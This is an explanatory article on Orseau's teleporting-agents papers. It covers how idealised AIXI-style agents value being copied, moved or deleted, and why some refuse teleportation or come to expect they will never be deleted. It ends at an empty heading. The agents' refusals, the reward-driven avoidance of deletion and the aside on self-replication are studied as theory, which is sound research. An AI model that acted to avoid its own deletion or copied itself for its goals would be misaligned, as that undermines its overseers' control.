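# Orseau's teleporting agents: how AIXI-like agents treat copying, deletion and identity

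## The question, the AIXI agent, and a world that can copy it

Laurent Orseau's teleporting agents are idealised computer programs that are offered a reward for letting their world move them from one machine to another. In a second version of the offer, the world first copies the program to the other machine, then deletes the original a moment later. Orseau, a computer scientist then at AgroParisTech and the research institute INRA in Paris, asked which of these offers a perfectly rational program would accept, and for how large a reward.

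Orseau published the answers in two companion papers in the 2014 proceedings of the AGI (artificial general intelligence) conference. In *The Multi-slot Framework*, he built a mathematical model of a world that can copy and delete the programs in it. In *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, he put the two offers to several programs in that model and proved how they respond. The AGI Conference's *Schedule* (2013) lists the two talks back to back on the afternoon of 3 August 2014.

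Orseau pointed out that software, unlike a human being, can already be teleported, with technology that engineers understand well. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Orseau, 2026) lists this among the advantages of digital over biological intelligence: an AI system could move from one computer to another, perhaps while running, and its operators can copy its code and memory, keep backups, and start or stop instances as needed. It is much less obvious how a system that plans ahead should treat these possibilities when its plans concern itself.

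### Parfit's two trips to Mars

Both offers come from a story the philosopher Derek Parfit told in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which Orseau cites as the background to the whole project. A traveller enters a cubicle on Earth and presses a green button. In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, a later reprint of the relevant sections, a Scanner destroys the traveller's brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. Radio carries the record to Mars in three minutes, and a Replicator builds an identical body there out of new matter. The person who wakes up on Mars remembers pressing the button and still has that morning's shaving cut. Parfit calls this Simple Teletransportation. Some readers of science fiction think it is the fastest way to travel, while others think the traveller dies on pressing the button and somebody else, exactly similar, walks out on Mars.

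Several years and many trips later, the traveller presses the button and stays awake. A New Scanner has recorded him without destroying him, so there is a Replica on Mars and an original on Earth, and they can talk over an intercom. But the scanner has damaged the original's heart, and he will die within a few days. The Replica tries to comfort him by promising to love his wife, care for his children and finish his book. The Replica feels nothing when the original pinches himself, and this Branch-Line Case pushes most people towards the view that the Replica is someone else.

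The same thing happens on Mars in both cases. Only the fate of the body on Earth differs, yet one case can look like travel and the other like dying and leaving a Replica behind. In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, Parfit grants that a Replica made during the original's lifetime seems to show that no Replica is ever the traveller, but argues that the question matters far less than people suppose.

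Orseau names the two procedures after computer editing commands. In cut/paste, which corresponds to Simple Teletransportation, the world moves the program, and only one program exists at any time. In copy/paste/delayed-delete, which corresponds to the Branch-Line Case, the world makes a copy elsewhere, both programs exist for a single time step, and then the world deletes the original. The match is imperfect because Parfit's traveller finds out about the heart damage only after pressing the button, whereas Orseau asks what someone who knew the procedure in advance would choose. Orseau also gives the program a reward R if it teleports and R' if it stays, so one can measure its reluctance to teleport by raising R until it chooses to teleport.

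Parfit reports W. V. Quine's complaint that such stories require our words to mean more than our past needs have made them mean. We never had to decide whether a Replica counts as "the same person", so perhaps there is nothing to decide. Parfit answers that the stories still bring out what we believe about ourselves. The complaint is weaker for software, because copying programs is routine. Orseau also changes the question so that it depends less on the word "same". A program that plans ahead chooses its actions for the sake of some future rewards. After a copy, these could be the rewards that arrive at the old machine, at the new one, or at both. Whoever writes the program has to settle which rewards count, deliberately or by accident.

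### AIMU and AIXI

An exact answer requires an exact program, preferably one whose choices can't be blamed on poor planning. Orseau used AIXI, a theoretical model of an optimal learning agent that Marcus Hutter developed in the early 2000s. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024), the current textbook, calls it "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior".

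An agent is anything that acts and observes. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes a repeating cycle in which the agent takes an action, such as moving a limb, and its environment, meaning everything outside the agent, sends back an observation, such as a camera image, and a number called the reward. Rewards can be rare. For example, a chess-playing agent might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. In Orseau's notation, the reward is part of the observation, and the agent reads it off as r(o). The agent's history, h, is the sequence of all actions and observations so far. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history.

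Suppose first that the agent already knows the true environment, μ. Hutter's name for this agent is AIMU. The value of taking action a after history h, and following a given policy from then on, is

V(h, a) = Σₒ μ(o | h, a) · [ r(o) + γ · V(h a o) ]

The sum runs over every observation o that might come next, and μ(o | h, a) is the probability of that observation given the history h and the action a. The brackets contain the reward that comes with the observation and the value of continuing from the longer history h a o. The same formula gives that value, so the recursion continues without end. AIMU follows the policy with the highest value, and when two policies tie, it takes the action that comes first in a fixed order.

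The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, keeps the infinite sum of rewards finite by giving later rewards less weight. If an agent receives the same reward R' at every step and γ = 0.9, the next reward counts in full, the one after it counts as 0.9 R', the third as 0.81 R', and so on. One step later, the agent faces the same stream of rewards, so the total value V satisfies V = R' + 0.9 V, which gives V = 10 R'. In general, a constant reward R' is worth R' / (1 − γ) in total, so with γ = 0.99 the same stream is worth 100 R'.

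How heavily an agent discounts future rewards can change its choices. Suppose AIMU can choose between a single immediate reward of 8 and a reward of 1 at every step forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the stream is worth 10 and AIMU takes it, but with γ = 0.8 the stream is worth only 5 and AIMU takes the 8. As Genewein and colleagues note, no trade-off between near and distant rewards is uniquely right in a task without an end, so somebody has to pick a discounting scheme.

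AIXI is designed for the harder case in which the true environment is unknown. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, calculates the value of a policy in each, and takes a weighted sum of the results. An environment ν gets the weight 2^−K(ν), where K(ν), its Kolmogorov complexity, is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Every additional bit halves the weight. An environment with a 3-bit program starts with weight 1/8 and one with a 5-bit program with 1/32, so AIXI initially gives the simpler one four times the weight. (Real programs are far longer, but the arithmetic is the same.) AIXI learns only by updating these weights. If the next observation contradicts the 3-bit program, AIXI drops it, and the 5-bit program then counts for more. For environments with some randomness, AIXI adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule instead of ruling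 environments out entirely.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute all these weights and values exactly. AIXI is optimal only in the sense that it has the highest expected reward on average over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. In any one environment, another agent may do better. This is enough for Orseau's purpose. If AIXI or one of its relatives turns down a teleporter, the refusal has to come from the value formula and from what the agent has had a chance to learn, since these agents don't miscalculate or run out of computing time.

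### Why copying breaks the single-agent model

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from body. AIXI acts on its world from outside, and nothing in that world can overwrite its policy. The usual comparison is to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons, and has no reason to think their own mind runs inside the game.

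The AIXI model cannot express the question of whether a clone's rewards might be the agent's own. In a list of open questions about an AIXI robot released into society, Hutter did ask whether it would replicate itself, and guessed that it probably would if it believed that clones would be useful for its own goals. That guess is sensible, but it treats the clone as a tool in the environment, with rewards separate from the agent's.

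The sum over o in the original formula relies on exactly one observation following each action, which fails when the world copies the agent. Suppose that after history h and action a the world makes two copies, one of which observes a reward of 5 and the other a reward of 0. If a fair coin decided between the two observations, each would have probability one half and the formula would give 2.5 for the next step. With copying, both observations happen, to two programs that both remember h and a. One could average the rewards and get 2.5 again, add them and get 5, or count only the reward of the program still on the old machine. The original formula does not determine which of these to use. If the world then deletes one of the two programs, that program has no next observation at all.

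Once the environment can copy agents, the phrase "my future observations" loses the definite meaning it has for AIMU. Orseau's first paper describes a world in which one can at least state the alternative meanings.

### Slots, copy sets and the order of a step

The multi-slot framework has infinitely many numbered memory spaces, called slots, which can be thought of as computers or robot bodies. At any moment, each slot is empty or holds one agent, and only finitely many are occupied. A single environment interacts with all the slots at once. The environment must be computable, but the agents need not be, so an incomputable agent like AIXI can occupy a slot.

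Time goes in steps, and each step has a fixed order.

1. Every agent produces an action and updates its own memory. The environment receives the list of actions, each with the number of the slot it came from.
2. The environment decides, for each occupied slot, into which slots to copy its contents. These destinations are the slot's copy set. The environment carries out all the copying at the same instant.
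3. The environment sends an observation to every slot that is now occupied.

The environment moves, duplicates and deletes agents only through copy sets. If the copy set of slot 1 is {1}, the agent in that slot stays there. If it is {2}, the agent moves to slot 2. If it is {1, 2}, there are now two agents, and if it is empty, there is none. An agent remains in its slot only if the environment copies it there, and any slot outside all the copy sets is empty afterwards. Because the copying is simultaneous, two agents can trade places. The only restriction is that a slot cannot receive contents from two sources.

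Every agent therefore has exactly one line of ancestors, however many descendants it has. In one of Orseau's examples, an agent occupies slots 8, 2, 3, 3 and 7 over five successive steps. Even when agents are copied, each one's past is a single sequence like this, so its history is as well defined as it was for AIXI.

The order of the stages also matters. Copying happens before agents receive their observations, so two new copies have identical memories but may immediately receive different observations. If they receive the same observations, they remain identical, and neither can tell from memory which slot it is in.

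Agents in this world do not know their slot number unless the environment includes it in an observation, and they do not see the copy sets or what other agents do. The environment can copy or delete an agent, but it has no access to the contents of the slots. It receives only the agent's actions, and it cannot read or edit the agent's policy or compute its decisions. Compared with the player of the video game, these agents are partly inside their world, because the world can duplicate and destroy them.

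### Keeping the agents apart

The general framework would let agents affect each other, for instance by competing for a slot or sending signals through the environment. Orseau ruled this out because how AIXI-like agents should reason about one another was an open problem. Under the restriction, an agent's memory holds only its history and policy. The environment must also be what Orseau calls history-based, meaning that an agent's copy set and the observations its copies receive may depend only on that agent's own history, its current action and the slot numbers involved, so what happens in slot 5 doesn't affect the agent in slot 1.

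This simplification rules out contact between copies. In Parfit's Branch-Line Case, the original and his Replica talk over an intercom, and the Replica's consolations are a good part of what makes the case so unsettling. In a history-based environment, two copies separate at the moment of copying and might as well live in separate universes from then on. They still have a common origin, because one program generates everything that happens to both, and the more their fates differ, the longer that program has to be. Slot numbers also still matter, because two agents with the same history may be treated differently if they are in different slots.

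Copying alone can produce a wide variety of experience, even when the environment ignores everything the agents do. Orseau describes an environment that copies every agent at every step, sending the observation 0 to the copy that stays and 1 to the copy in a new slot. After t steps there are 2^t agents. For any deterministic single-agent world whose observations are 0s and 1s, exactly one of these agents has a history that fits that world at every moment. To see why, suppose exactly one agent's history fits so far. After that agent acts, the single-agent world would produce either 0 or 1. One of the agent's two copies sees 0 and the other sees 1, so exactly one of them still fits. After enough steps, for example, there is an agent whose entire history reads like a series of chess games, although the environment contains no chess.

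To an agent on the inside, a fair coin that produced the 0s and 1s would look the same as copying, although the coin gives a run of t zeros with probability 2^−t and copying makes it certain that some agent sees that run. The theorem also depends on the order of the stages, because if the agent received its observation before it was copied, both copies would remember the same one.

Orseau's second offer, copy/paste/delayed-delete, needs only two slots for its first three steps. The table shows these steps for an agent that starts alone in slot 1, as all of Orseau's agents do. Action 0 is to stay, for a reward of R', and action 1 is to teleport. After a copy, the program in the old slot sees 0 and the one in the new slot sees R.

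| Step | Agent in slot | Action | Copy set | Observation | Occupied slots afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 (stay) | {1} | R' in slot 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 (teleport) | {1, 2} | 0 in slot 1, R in slot 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 or 1 | empty | none | |
| 3 | 2 | 0 (stay) | {2} | R' in slot 2 | 2 |

One agent is left at the end. It remembers staying for R', teleporting for R, and staying again for R'. Nothing in its memory shows that, for one step, another program had an equal claim to the same past. That program remembered staying for R' and then teleporting for no reward, and its one remaining action could not help it.

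At step 2, when the agent in slot 1 is about to choose, both of these programs are still in the future. The protocol determines what each will receive, but not which one the agent should plan for. Orseau found no single obvious way to extend AIMU's formula to settle this.

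## Three definitions of an agent's future, tested on two teleporters

The first of Orseau's two papers, published in *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider, 2014), lists nine ways to decide which future observations belong to an agent, and ends the list with "etc." Some are natural, such as counting whatever arrives in the slot the agent now occupies, or whatever all of its copies receive. Others are deliberately strange. One agent counts the observation in slot 2 at the first step, slot 3 at the second and slot 5 at the third, following the prime numbers. Another counts the observations of every agent that has ever produced the actions 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. A third counts only the observations of whichever of its copies get the lowest reward.

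The framework permits all of these definitions. The environment fixes the probability of every observation in every slot, so each definition specifies which rewards to add up. An ideal planner would maximise the rewards in the prime-numbered slots as competently as those in its own, so skill at planning doesn't determine which rewards an agent should maximise.

Orseau hoped to learn about identity by watching what agents choose. In the slides for his conference talk, *The Multi-Slot Framework* (Orseau, 2014), he proposed that if a rational agent turns down a reward for some action, then some other consequence of the action fails to preserve the agent's identity, and the agent that would collect the reward is not the agent that acts. He applied this test to three versions of AIMU.

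### Estimating the slot

All three agents know how the environment works, but they may not know where in it they are. Suppose the environment copies an agent from slot 1 into slots 1 and 2 and sends both copies the same observation. The copies now have the same history, so each assigns probability 1/2 to each slot. If the environment then sends a 0 to slot 1 and a 5 to slot 2, their histories differ, and each copy can work out which slot it is in.

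In general, the probability that an agent with history h is in slot i is

P(i | h) = μ(the agent in slot i has history h) / Σⱼ μ(the agent in slot j has history h)

If the environment is deterministic, the denominator is the number of agents with that history. Otherwise, each agent is weighted by its probability of existing. Suppose the environment makes the second copy only when a fair coin lands tails. Slot 1 then certainly holds an agent with history h, and slot 2 holds one with probability 1/2, so the denominator is 1.5. An agent with that history gives slot 1 a probability of 1/1.5, or 2/3, and slot 2 the remaining 1/3.

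### Three value functions

The copy-centred agent, which Orseau also calls a "contentist", counts the rewards of all its direct copies. Write i→j for the event that the environment copies the agent from slot i into slot j. The value of action a after history h is then

V_copy(h, a) = Σᵢ P(i | h) · Σⱼ w(i→j) · Σₒ μ(i→j, o | h, a) · [ r(o) + γ · V_copy(h a o) ]

From left to right in the formula, the agent estimates its current slot, considers each slot the environment may copy it into, gives each copy a weight w, and averages over what that copy may observe. The two terms in brackets are the same as in AIMU's formula. The weight w(i→j) is the probability that the agent is copied into slot j, divided by the sum of these probabilities over all slots. If copying is deterministic, each copy's weight is one divided by the size of the copy set, so two copies get 1/2 each.

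The weights do not cancel the risk of deletion. If the environment tosses a coin to decide whether to keep the agent in its slot or delete it, the one possible copy has a weight of 1, but the factor μ(i→j, o | h, a) still halves its contribution.

Slot-centred agents, or "locationists", follow a place instead. The static one counts only what arrives in one slot s, chosen in advance:

V_static(h, a) = Σₒ μ(s→s, o | h, a, always in s) · [ r(o) + γ · V_static(h a o) ]

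Orseau compares the slot to a bank account whose balance the agent wants to maximise, without caring about the balance of any other account. All the agent's copies want to maximise the same account, including copies in other slots. The condition "always in s" restricts the sum to cases where the agent has never left the slot. Without it, the agent would have to predict what other agents might do after moving into the slot, which is the interaction problem Orseau had set aside.

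The dynamic slot-centred agent counts the rewards in whichever slot it believes it occupies now. It takes two formulas to define:

V_dyn(h, a) = Σᵢ P(i | h) · Vᵢ(h, a)

Vᵢ(h, a) = Σₒ μ(i→i, o | h, a) · [ r(o) + γ · Vᵢ(h a o, a*) ]

Here Vᵢ is the value of the action for slot i alone, and a* is the action the agent will take at the next step, which is the one with the highest V_dyn at that point. The definition uses this action rather than the best one for slot i because the agent's successor may no longer know that it is in slot i, and so may not choose the best action for that slot.

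### Planning around a successor that has lost its place

Orseau required every agent to be time-consistent, meaning that it must act in a future situation as it predicted it would. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives two ordinary examples of planners failing to do this. In the first, people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but once the 30 days have passed, they take the $100 rather than wait a day for the $110. In the second, an agent looks only two steps ahead in a world where the payoff for stopping grows a little at every step. It always plans to stop at the next step, so it never stops and collects nothing.

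Those failures come from the discounting. Lattimore and Hutter show that when a reward's weight depends only on how far in the future it is, discounting by a constant factor γ is the only scheme that avoids them. Orseau's agents use this scheme, but copying causes the same problem in a different way.

Suppose a dynamic agent knows it is in slot 1 and is offered the chance to be copied. If it accepts, the environment will copy it into slots 1 and 2 and send both copies the same observation. Each copy then chooses between action x, which gives a reward of 3 in slot 1 and 0 in slot 2, and action y, which gives 2 in slot 1 and 4 in slot 2. If the agent declines, it is not copied and gets a reward of 2.5 at the step when the copies would have received theirs. Judged by slot 1 alone, the best plan is to accept and then choose x. But the copy in slot 1 will think it is equally likely to be in either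 slot, so it will expect 1.5 from x and 3 from y, and will choose y. Slot 1 would then get only 2, so the agent does better to decline.

This is why the dynamic formula evaluates slot i but uses V_dyn to choose the action. Lattimore and Hutter give much the same advice for an agent whose preferences will change. It should treat its future selves as other players in a game, work out what they will do, and choose the best action given that. The copy-centred agent faces a milder form of the restriction. Even if it can work out its slot now, its formula is not allowed to pass the slot number on to V_copy(h a o), because the agent at the next step will know only its history.

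### Cut/paste

In cut/paste, only one agent exists at any time, so AIMU always knows which slot it occupies, and the single copy always has a weight of 1.

For the copy-centred agent, staying is worth R' + γV and moving is worth R + γV, where V is the value of everything afterwards. V is the same in both cases because the environment offers the same two rewards in every slot, whatever the agent did before. Orseau's Proposition 1 follows, which states that the agent moves whenever R exceeds R' and stays whenever R' exceeds R. If the two are equal, the tie-breaking rule selects action 0, so the agent stays.

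For the dynamic agent, staying is worth at least R'. Moving is worth 0, because nothing is copied back into the old slot and the sum for that slot has no terms. The reward R is not part of the calculation, so by Proposition 2 the agent stays whenever R' is positive, however large R is. The static agent for slot 1 does the same.

The two slot-centred agents would differ only if someone forced them to move. A dynamic agent moved to slot 2 would then count only slot 2 and refuse to leave it. A static agent moved there would still count only slot 1, where it can no longer earn anything, so all its actions would have a value of 0. It would also stay, but only because ties are broken in favour of action 0.

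These refusals depend on R' being positive. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved that an agent of this kind treats the end of its observations exactly like an endless series of zero rewards. If rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death as long as some alternative has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it seeks death, because zero is the highest value available. Orseau's experiments exclude negative rewards. With R' = −1, his slot-centred agents would enter the teleporter at once, whatever R was, because an empty slot yields zero while staying would keep yielding −1. So these agents refuse because staying brings positive rewards, not because they have a general attachment to a place.

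### Copy/paste/delayed-delete

In delayed-delete, the copy in the old slot, which will be deleted, observes 0, and the copy in the new slot observes R. Each copy can work out its slot from its observation, so slot uncertainty again has no effect.

Let V be the value, for the copy-centred agent, of choosing to copy at every opportunity. The copy in the new slot gets R and is then in the same position as the agent was before, so its future is worth R + γV. The copy in the old slot gets 0 and then nothing. With a weight of 1/2 on each,

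V = ½ · (R + γV) + ½ · 0, which gives V = R / (2 − γ)

Never copying is worth R' / (1 − γ). It is enough to compare these two policies, because the choice looks the same every time it comes up, and if copying is best once it is best always. The agent therefore copies only if

R > R' · (2 − γ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 the reward for teleporting has to exceed 11R', and with γ = 0.99 it has to exceed 101R'. This is Proposition 4. (One line of Orseau's printed proof attaches the copying to action 0 and the reward R to the old slot. The definition of the environment has it the other way round, and the result follows from the definition.)

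A single trip shows where the 11 comes from. Let R' = 1 and γ = 0.9, so that staying forever is worth 10. If the agent teleports once and then stays put, the surviving copy gets R now and later rewards worth 9. The agent counts only half of this total, so the total has to reach 20 to match the 10 from staying, which requires R to be 11. In cut/paste the survivor's total only had to reach 10, so a reward of 1 was enough.

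The more weight the agent gives to future rewards, the larger R must be for it to choose copying. If γ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward, and R must be more than 2R'. As γ approaches 1, the required R grows without limit, because the value of staying grows without limit while the value of always copying, R / (2 − γ), never exceeds R, the reward for a single trip. The agent is this reluctant only because of a copy that exists for a single step and can't affect anything.

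The dynamic agent refuses to be copied, whatever it is offered, as long as R' is positive (Proposition 5). Its old slot is refilled this time, but only with a copy that receives a reward of 0 and then disappears, so copying is still worth 0 to the agent. The static agent refuses for the same reason.

These results complicate Orseau's test. If agents are offered R = 5R' to use the delayed-delete teleporter and γ is 0.9, the copy-centred agent and both slot-centred agents decline. But the copy-centred agent counts the survivor's rewards as its own, and would accept R = 12R'. An agent's refusal therefore shows that it regards the survivor as someone else only if it would refuse however large R was.

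### Should the copies count equally?

The whole difference between R' and 11R' comes from the weight of 1/2. Orseau says he chose equal weights "arbitrarily", but he gives a reason for making the weights share a fixed total, which is that the value could be infinite if every copy counted in full. For example, if the number of agents doubled at every step and each agent received a reward of 1, an agent with γ = 0.9 would add 2 for the first step, 3.6 for the second, 6.48 for the third, and so on without end. Every action would have an infinite value, so the agent could not compare them.

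That can't happen in the delayed-delete environment, which never contains more than two agents at once. If both copies count in full there, a policy of always copying is worth R / (1 − γ), and the agent accepts whenever R exceeds R', as in cut/paste. The factor of 11 is thus a side effect of a rule Orseau needed for other environments.

Keeping the value finite doesn't require equal weights either. Any weights that add up to 1 would do. Orseau did not try others, but the calculation is short. Give the surviving copy a weight of p and the doomed copy the remaining 1 − p. Then V = p(R + γV), which makes always copying worth pR / (1 − γp), and the agent copies only if

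R > R' · (1 − γp) / (p(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.9 and p = 1/2 this is Orseau's 11R'. With p = 0.9 it drops to about 2.1R', and with p = 1 it is R', so the agent no longer minds the delayed deletion. The odd agent on Orseau's list that counts only its worst-off copy has p = 0 here and refuses however large the reward. It would still use the cut/paste teleporter, because its only copy there is also its worst-off one.

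With equal weighting, the threshold also depends on how many short-lived copies the machine makes, even though the survivor's life is the same in every case. If the machine made two short-lived copies alongside the survivor, each of the three would have a weight of 1/3, and the threshold at γ = 0.9 would rise to 21R'. A third short-lived copy would raise it to 31R'.

Whether this is reasonable depends on what the weights mean. In his slides, Orseau offered two readings. The agent either "cares" about all its direct copies equally or predicts that it will "become" one of them without knowing which. On the second reading, 1/2 is a probability, and the agent's reluctance is an ordinary fear of death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an equivalent example with a real risk of death. One action is safe and gives a reward of 1. The other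 gives a reward of 2, but with probability 1/2 the world ends before the reward arrives. With a discount factor of 1/2, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. The copy-centred agent with R' = 1, R = 2 and γ = 1/2 gets 2 and 4/3, which are the same values doubled, because Wyeth and Hutter already discount the first reward once. This agent therefore considers a procedure that someone is certain to survive as bad as a coin toss that may leave no survivors.

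On the second reading, AIMU knows the environment, so it knows before the copying that the program in slot 2 will survive and the program in slot 1 won't. Nothing about this is random. The reading assumes that AIMU doesn't know which of the two it will be, but nothing in the framework makes that a fact to be known. The first reading avoids this problem, but it is hard to see why caring about a second copy should halve the concern for the first. On both readings, the 1/2 is an added assumption that doesn't follow from the model.

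The weights could instead be based on similarity. In *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, Leuenberger (2014) gives a future state of mind b a weight of 2^−K(b|a), up to a constant factor, where a is the present state and K(b|a) is the length of the shortest program that computes b from a. To judge a teleporter, Leuenberger would take the average weight of a traveller's state one day after the trip, given their state one day before it, and divide it by the weight across two days at home. If the ratio is close to one, the teleporter is an acceptable way to travel, and if it is close to zero, using it is equivalent to suicide. This doesn't settle Orseau's case, because the two copies differ in a single observation and similarity hardly favours either of them. The unknown constant factor can also hide the difference between a weight of 1/2 and a weight of 1.

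The table gives the conditions under which each agent teleports, assuming R' is positive and the agent knows its environment. Agents that have to learn about the copying from their own histories can behave quite differently.

| Agent | Cut/paste | Copy/paste/delayed-delete |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-centred, equal weights | R > R' | R > R'(2 − γ)/(1 − γ), i.e. 11R' at γ = 0.9 and 101R' at γ = 0.99 |
| Copy-centred, weight p on the survivor | R > R' | R > R'(1 − γp)/(p(1 − γ)) |
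| Static slot-centred, starting in its own slot | never | never |
| Dynamic slot-centred | never | never |

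## Agents that must learn what happens to them

AIMU knows in advance which copy the world will delete. A learning agent has only its own history to go on, and an agent that still exists to choose has never been the deleted copy. So with a discount factor of 0.9 and R = 2R', copy-centred AIMU declines the delayed-delete teleporter, while ordinary AIXI, given enough of the right experience, uses it every time.

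### What AIXI learns from a teleporter

The definition of ordinary AIXI does not include slots or copies. In every environment it considers, at most one observation follows each action. Orseau could still place it in a slot, because a program in the multi-slot world builds up the same kind of history as AIXI does in other environments.

In cut/paste, that history fits a very simple single-agent environment in which action 0 always gives a reward of R' and action 1 always gives a reward of R. Orseau states the result as Proposition 3 of the second Orseau paper in the volume edited by Goertzel and colleagues. For rewards between 0 and 1 and any margin ε > 0, there is a history after which AIXI prefers teleporting if R > R' + ε and prefers staying if R' > R + ε.

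To prove this, Orseau divides the environments that fit the history so far into two groups. The first contains those that no future sequence of actions could tell apart from the simple one, and has a total weight of w. The rest have a total weight of u. They might promise anything, but never more than a reward of 1 at every step, which is worth 1 / (1 − γ). Teleporting is therefore certain to look better if

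R > R' + (u / w) · 1 / (1 − γ)

If γ = 0.9 and u is one tenth of w, the required margin is 1, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The margin falls to 0.01 when u is a thousandth of w. To reduce u, the agent has to rule out the rival environments with the most weight by trying actions for which they make different predictions.

The proposition only establishes that such a history exists, and AIXI might not produce it when it chooses its own actions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. If it starts out with a high weight on environments in which teleporting gives no reward, it may never learn otherwise.

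Proposition 6 extends the result to delayed-delete, because whenever an agent can choose copying, its history is identical to one from cut/paste. AIXI therefore needs R to exceed R' by only ε, whereas the informed copy-centred agent needs R to exceed 11R'.

### The copies that cannot report back

Suppose AIXI uses the delayed-delete teleporter three times. The world produces six observations, three 0s and three Rs. The first program the world deletes has only 0 in its memory, the second has R, 0, the third has R, R, 0, and the survivor has R, R, R.

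Each deleted program received evidence that something was wrong, because teleporting should have given it a reward of R. But it had only one action left, which could change nothing. Anyone who asks AIXI whether it will teleport again is asking a copy that survived. Orseau calls this a kind of "anthropic effect" and concludes that AIXI never expects to be the copy that the world deletes.

Whether AIXI is making a mistake depends on which programs are counted. Before each copying, an experienced AIXI gives a probability close to 1 to observing R. Two programs then remember making this prediction, and each time, one of them sees it fail. The prediction is therefore right half the time across all the programs, but always right across those that go on to make further choices.

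### Death as missing probability

Martin and colleagues found a similar bias in worlds without any copying. They started from the fact that AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. This happens because AIXI's mixture includes programs that at some point compute forever without producing another observation, and no general procedure can find and remove them all. If the mixture gives a probability of 0.6 to observing 0 and 0.3 to observing 1, then 0.1 is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die, meaning that it will receive no further observations.

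They then proved what happens to this estimate as AIXI survives. Take a risky world and a safe twin, which produces the same observations in the same proportions but never kills the agent. AIXI's weight on the risky world, relative to the safe one, never rises, and it falls whenever the agent survives a step that carried a risk. If the risk is 1/2 per step and the two worlds start with equal weights, the ratio is 1/2 after one step and 1/1024 after ten. Only the agent's death could count in favour of the risky world, and a dead agent learns nothing from it. In the limit, the estimated probability of death along the agent's actual path goes to zero, whatever the true risk is. (An agent that faces a constant risk will almost certainly not live to see this limit. The proof still covers the lucky histories, because it bounds AIXI's errors using the safe twin's probabilities.)

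This can reverse the agent's choices. Wyeth and Hutter's gamble gives a reward of 2 instead of 1 but ends the world half the time. An agent that knows these odds values always gambling at 2/3 and always playing safe at 1. An agent that starts with equal weights on this world and an otherwise identical one where gambling is safe values gambling at almost 2 after surviving it ten times.

The estimate falls only for risks the agent has taken. Martin and colleagues write that "AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal." In their example, one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never survives a jump, and the relative weight it gives the deadly world stays the same.

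A teleporter is like the cliff if AIXI has never used it, and like the gamble if AIXI has used it often. But AIXI's confidence is more mistaken in the case of the gamble, which may leave no survivor. Anyone who bet on the agent's survival at AIXI's odds would soon be ruined. The teleporter always leaves a survivor who collects R, as AIXI expects, but AIXI fails to account for the other program.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the missing probability has much to do with death. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of dying, and they propose interpreting it as the agent's ignorance instead. The missing 0.1 could then belong to any continuation, and the agent has no basis for dividing it among them. The selection effect occurs under either interpretation, because it requires only a world that stops sending observations to some agents.

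### Duplicating a predictor

AIXI predicts by Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that fits the observations so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. People have debated informally what such a predictor should expect when someone duplicates the observer. Suppose its observations come from a camera that someone is about to replace with two identical ones in different places. Some programs describe the physical world and then output what the first new camera sees, while others output what the second sees. Neither kind has a clear advantage unless one camera is easier to pick out, for example because a huge iron arrow points at it. A program that outputs both views has to locate two cameras, so it is probably longer. On this account, the predictor expects one view or the other, at roughly even odds.

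One objection is that duplication leaves two observers, and both views occur, so there is no single observer whose location is uncertain. Another is that nobody can know the odds, because they depend on which programs are shortest. No one can compute that in general, and the answer varies with the programming language used to measure length.

If the odds were even, Orseau's weight of 1/2 would no longer be an arbitrary choice, but the predictor would soon abandon it in a delayed-delete teleporter. Before the first trip, the predictor might consider it about equally simple that its observations will continue in the old slot, in the new slot, or in one chosen by a coin toss on each trip. After three trips, the survivor remembers R, R, R, which rules out the old slot and favours the new slot over the coin toss by 8 to 1. After ten trips the ratio is 1,024 to 1, as it was for the gambler. The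 predictor would start about as cautious as the copy-centred agent and lose its caution within a few trips.

*Law without law* (Müller, 2017) treats universal induction as something like a law of nature. The theory starts with the state of an observer, a string of bits that contains all of the observer's memories and current observations, and doesn't assume an external world. It postulates that universal induction fixes the objective chance of each possible next state. Roughly, the easier it is to compress a future state given the present one, the more likely that state is. Müller lists Parfit's teletransportation among the puzzles that motivate the theory. In his example, an observer knows that someone will scan her in her sleep and simulate her on a computer. The chance that she "wakes up" in the simulation depends only on her present state, whatever she believes about it.

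In Orseau's framework, the environment determines what each slot receives and an agent's prediction can be wrong, whereas in Müller's theory the ideal prediction is itself the chance of what an observer experiences next. The planned deletion of a copy would affect what a traveller sees next only if the traveller's own state contained some information about it. Müller also derives what he calls "subjective immortality" for certain extreme situations. This resembles AIXI's optimism, except that in Müller's theory it would be a fact about what observers experience. His theory supplies the fact about "becoming" one copy that Orseau's framework lacks, but only as a postulate.

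### Telling the agent about the copies

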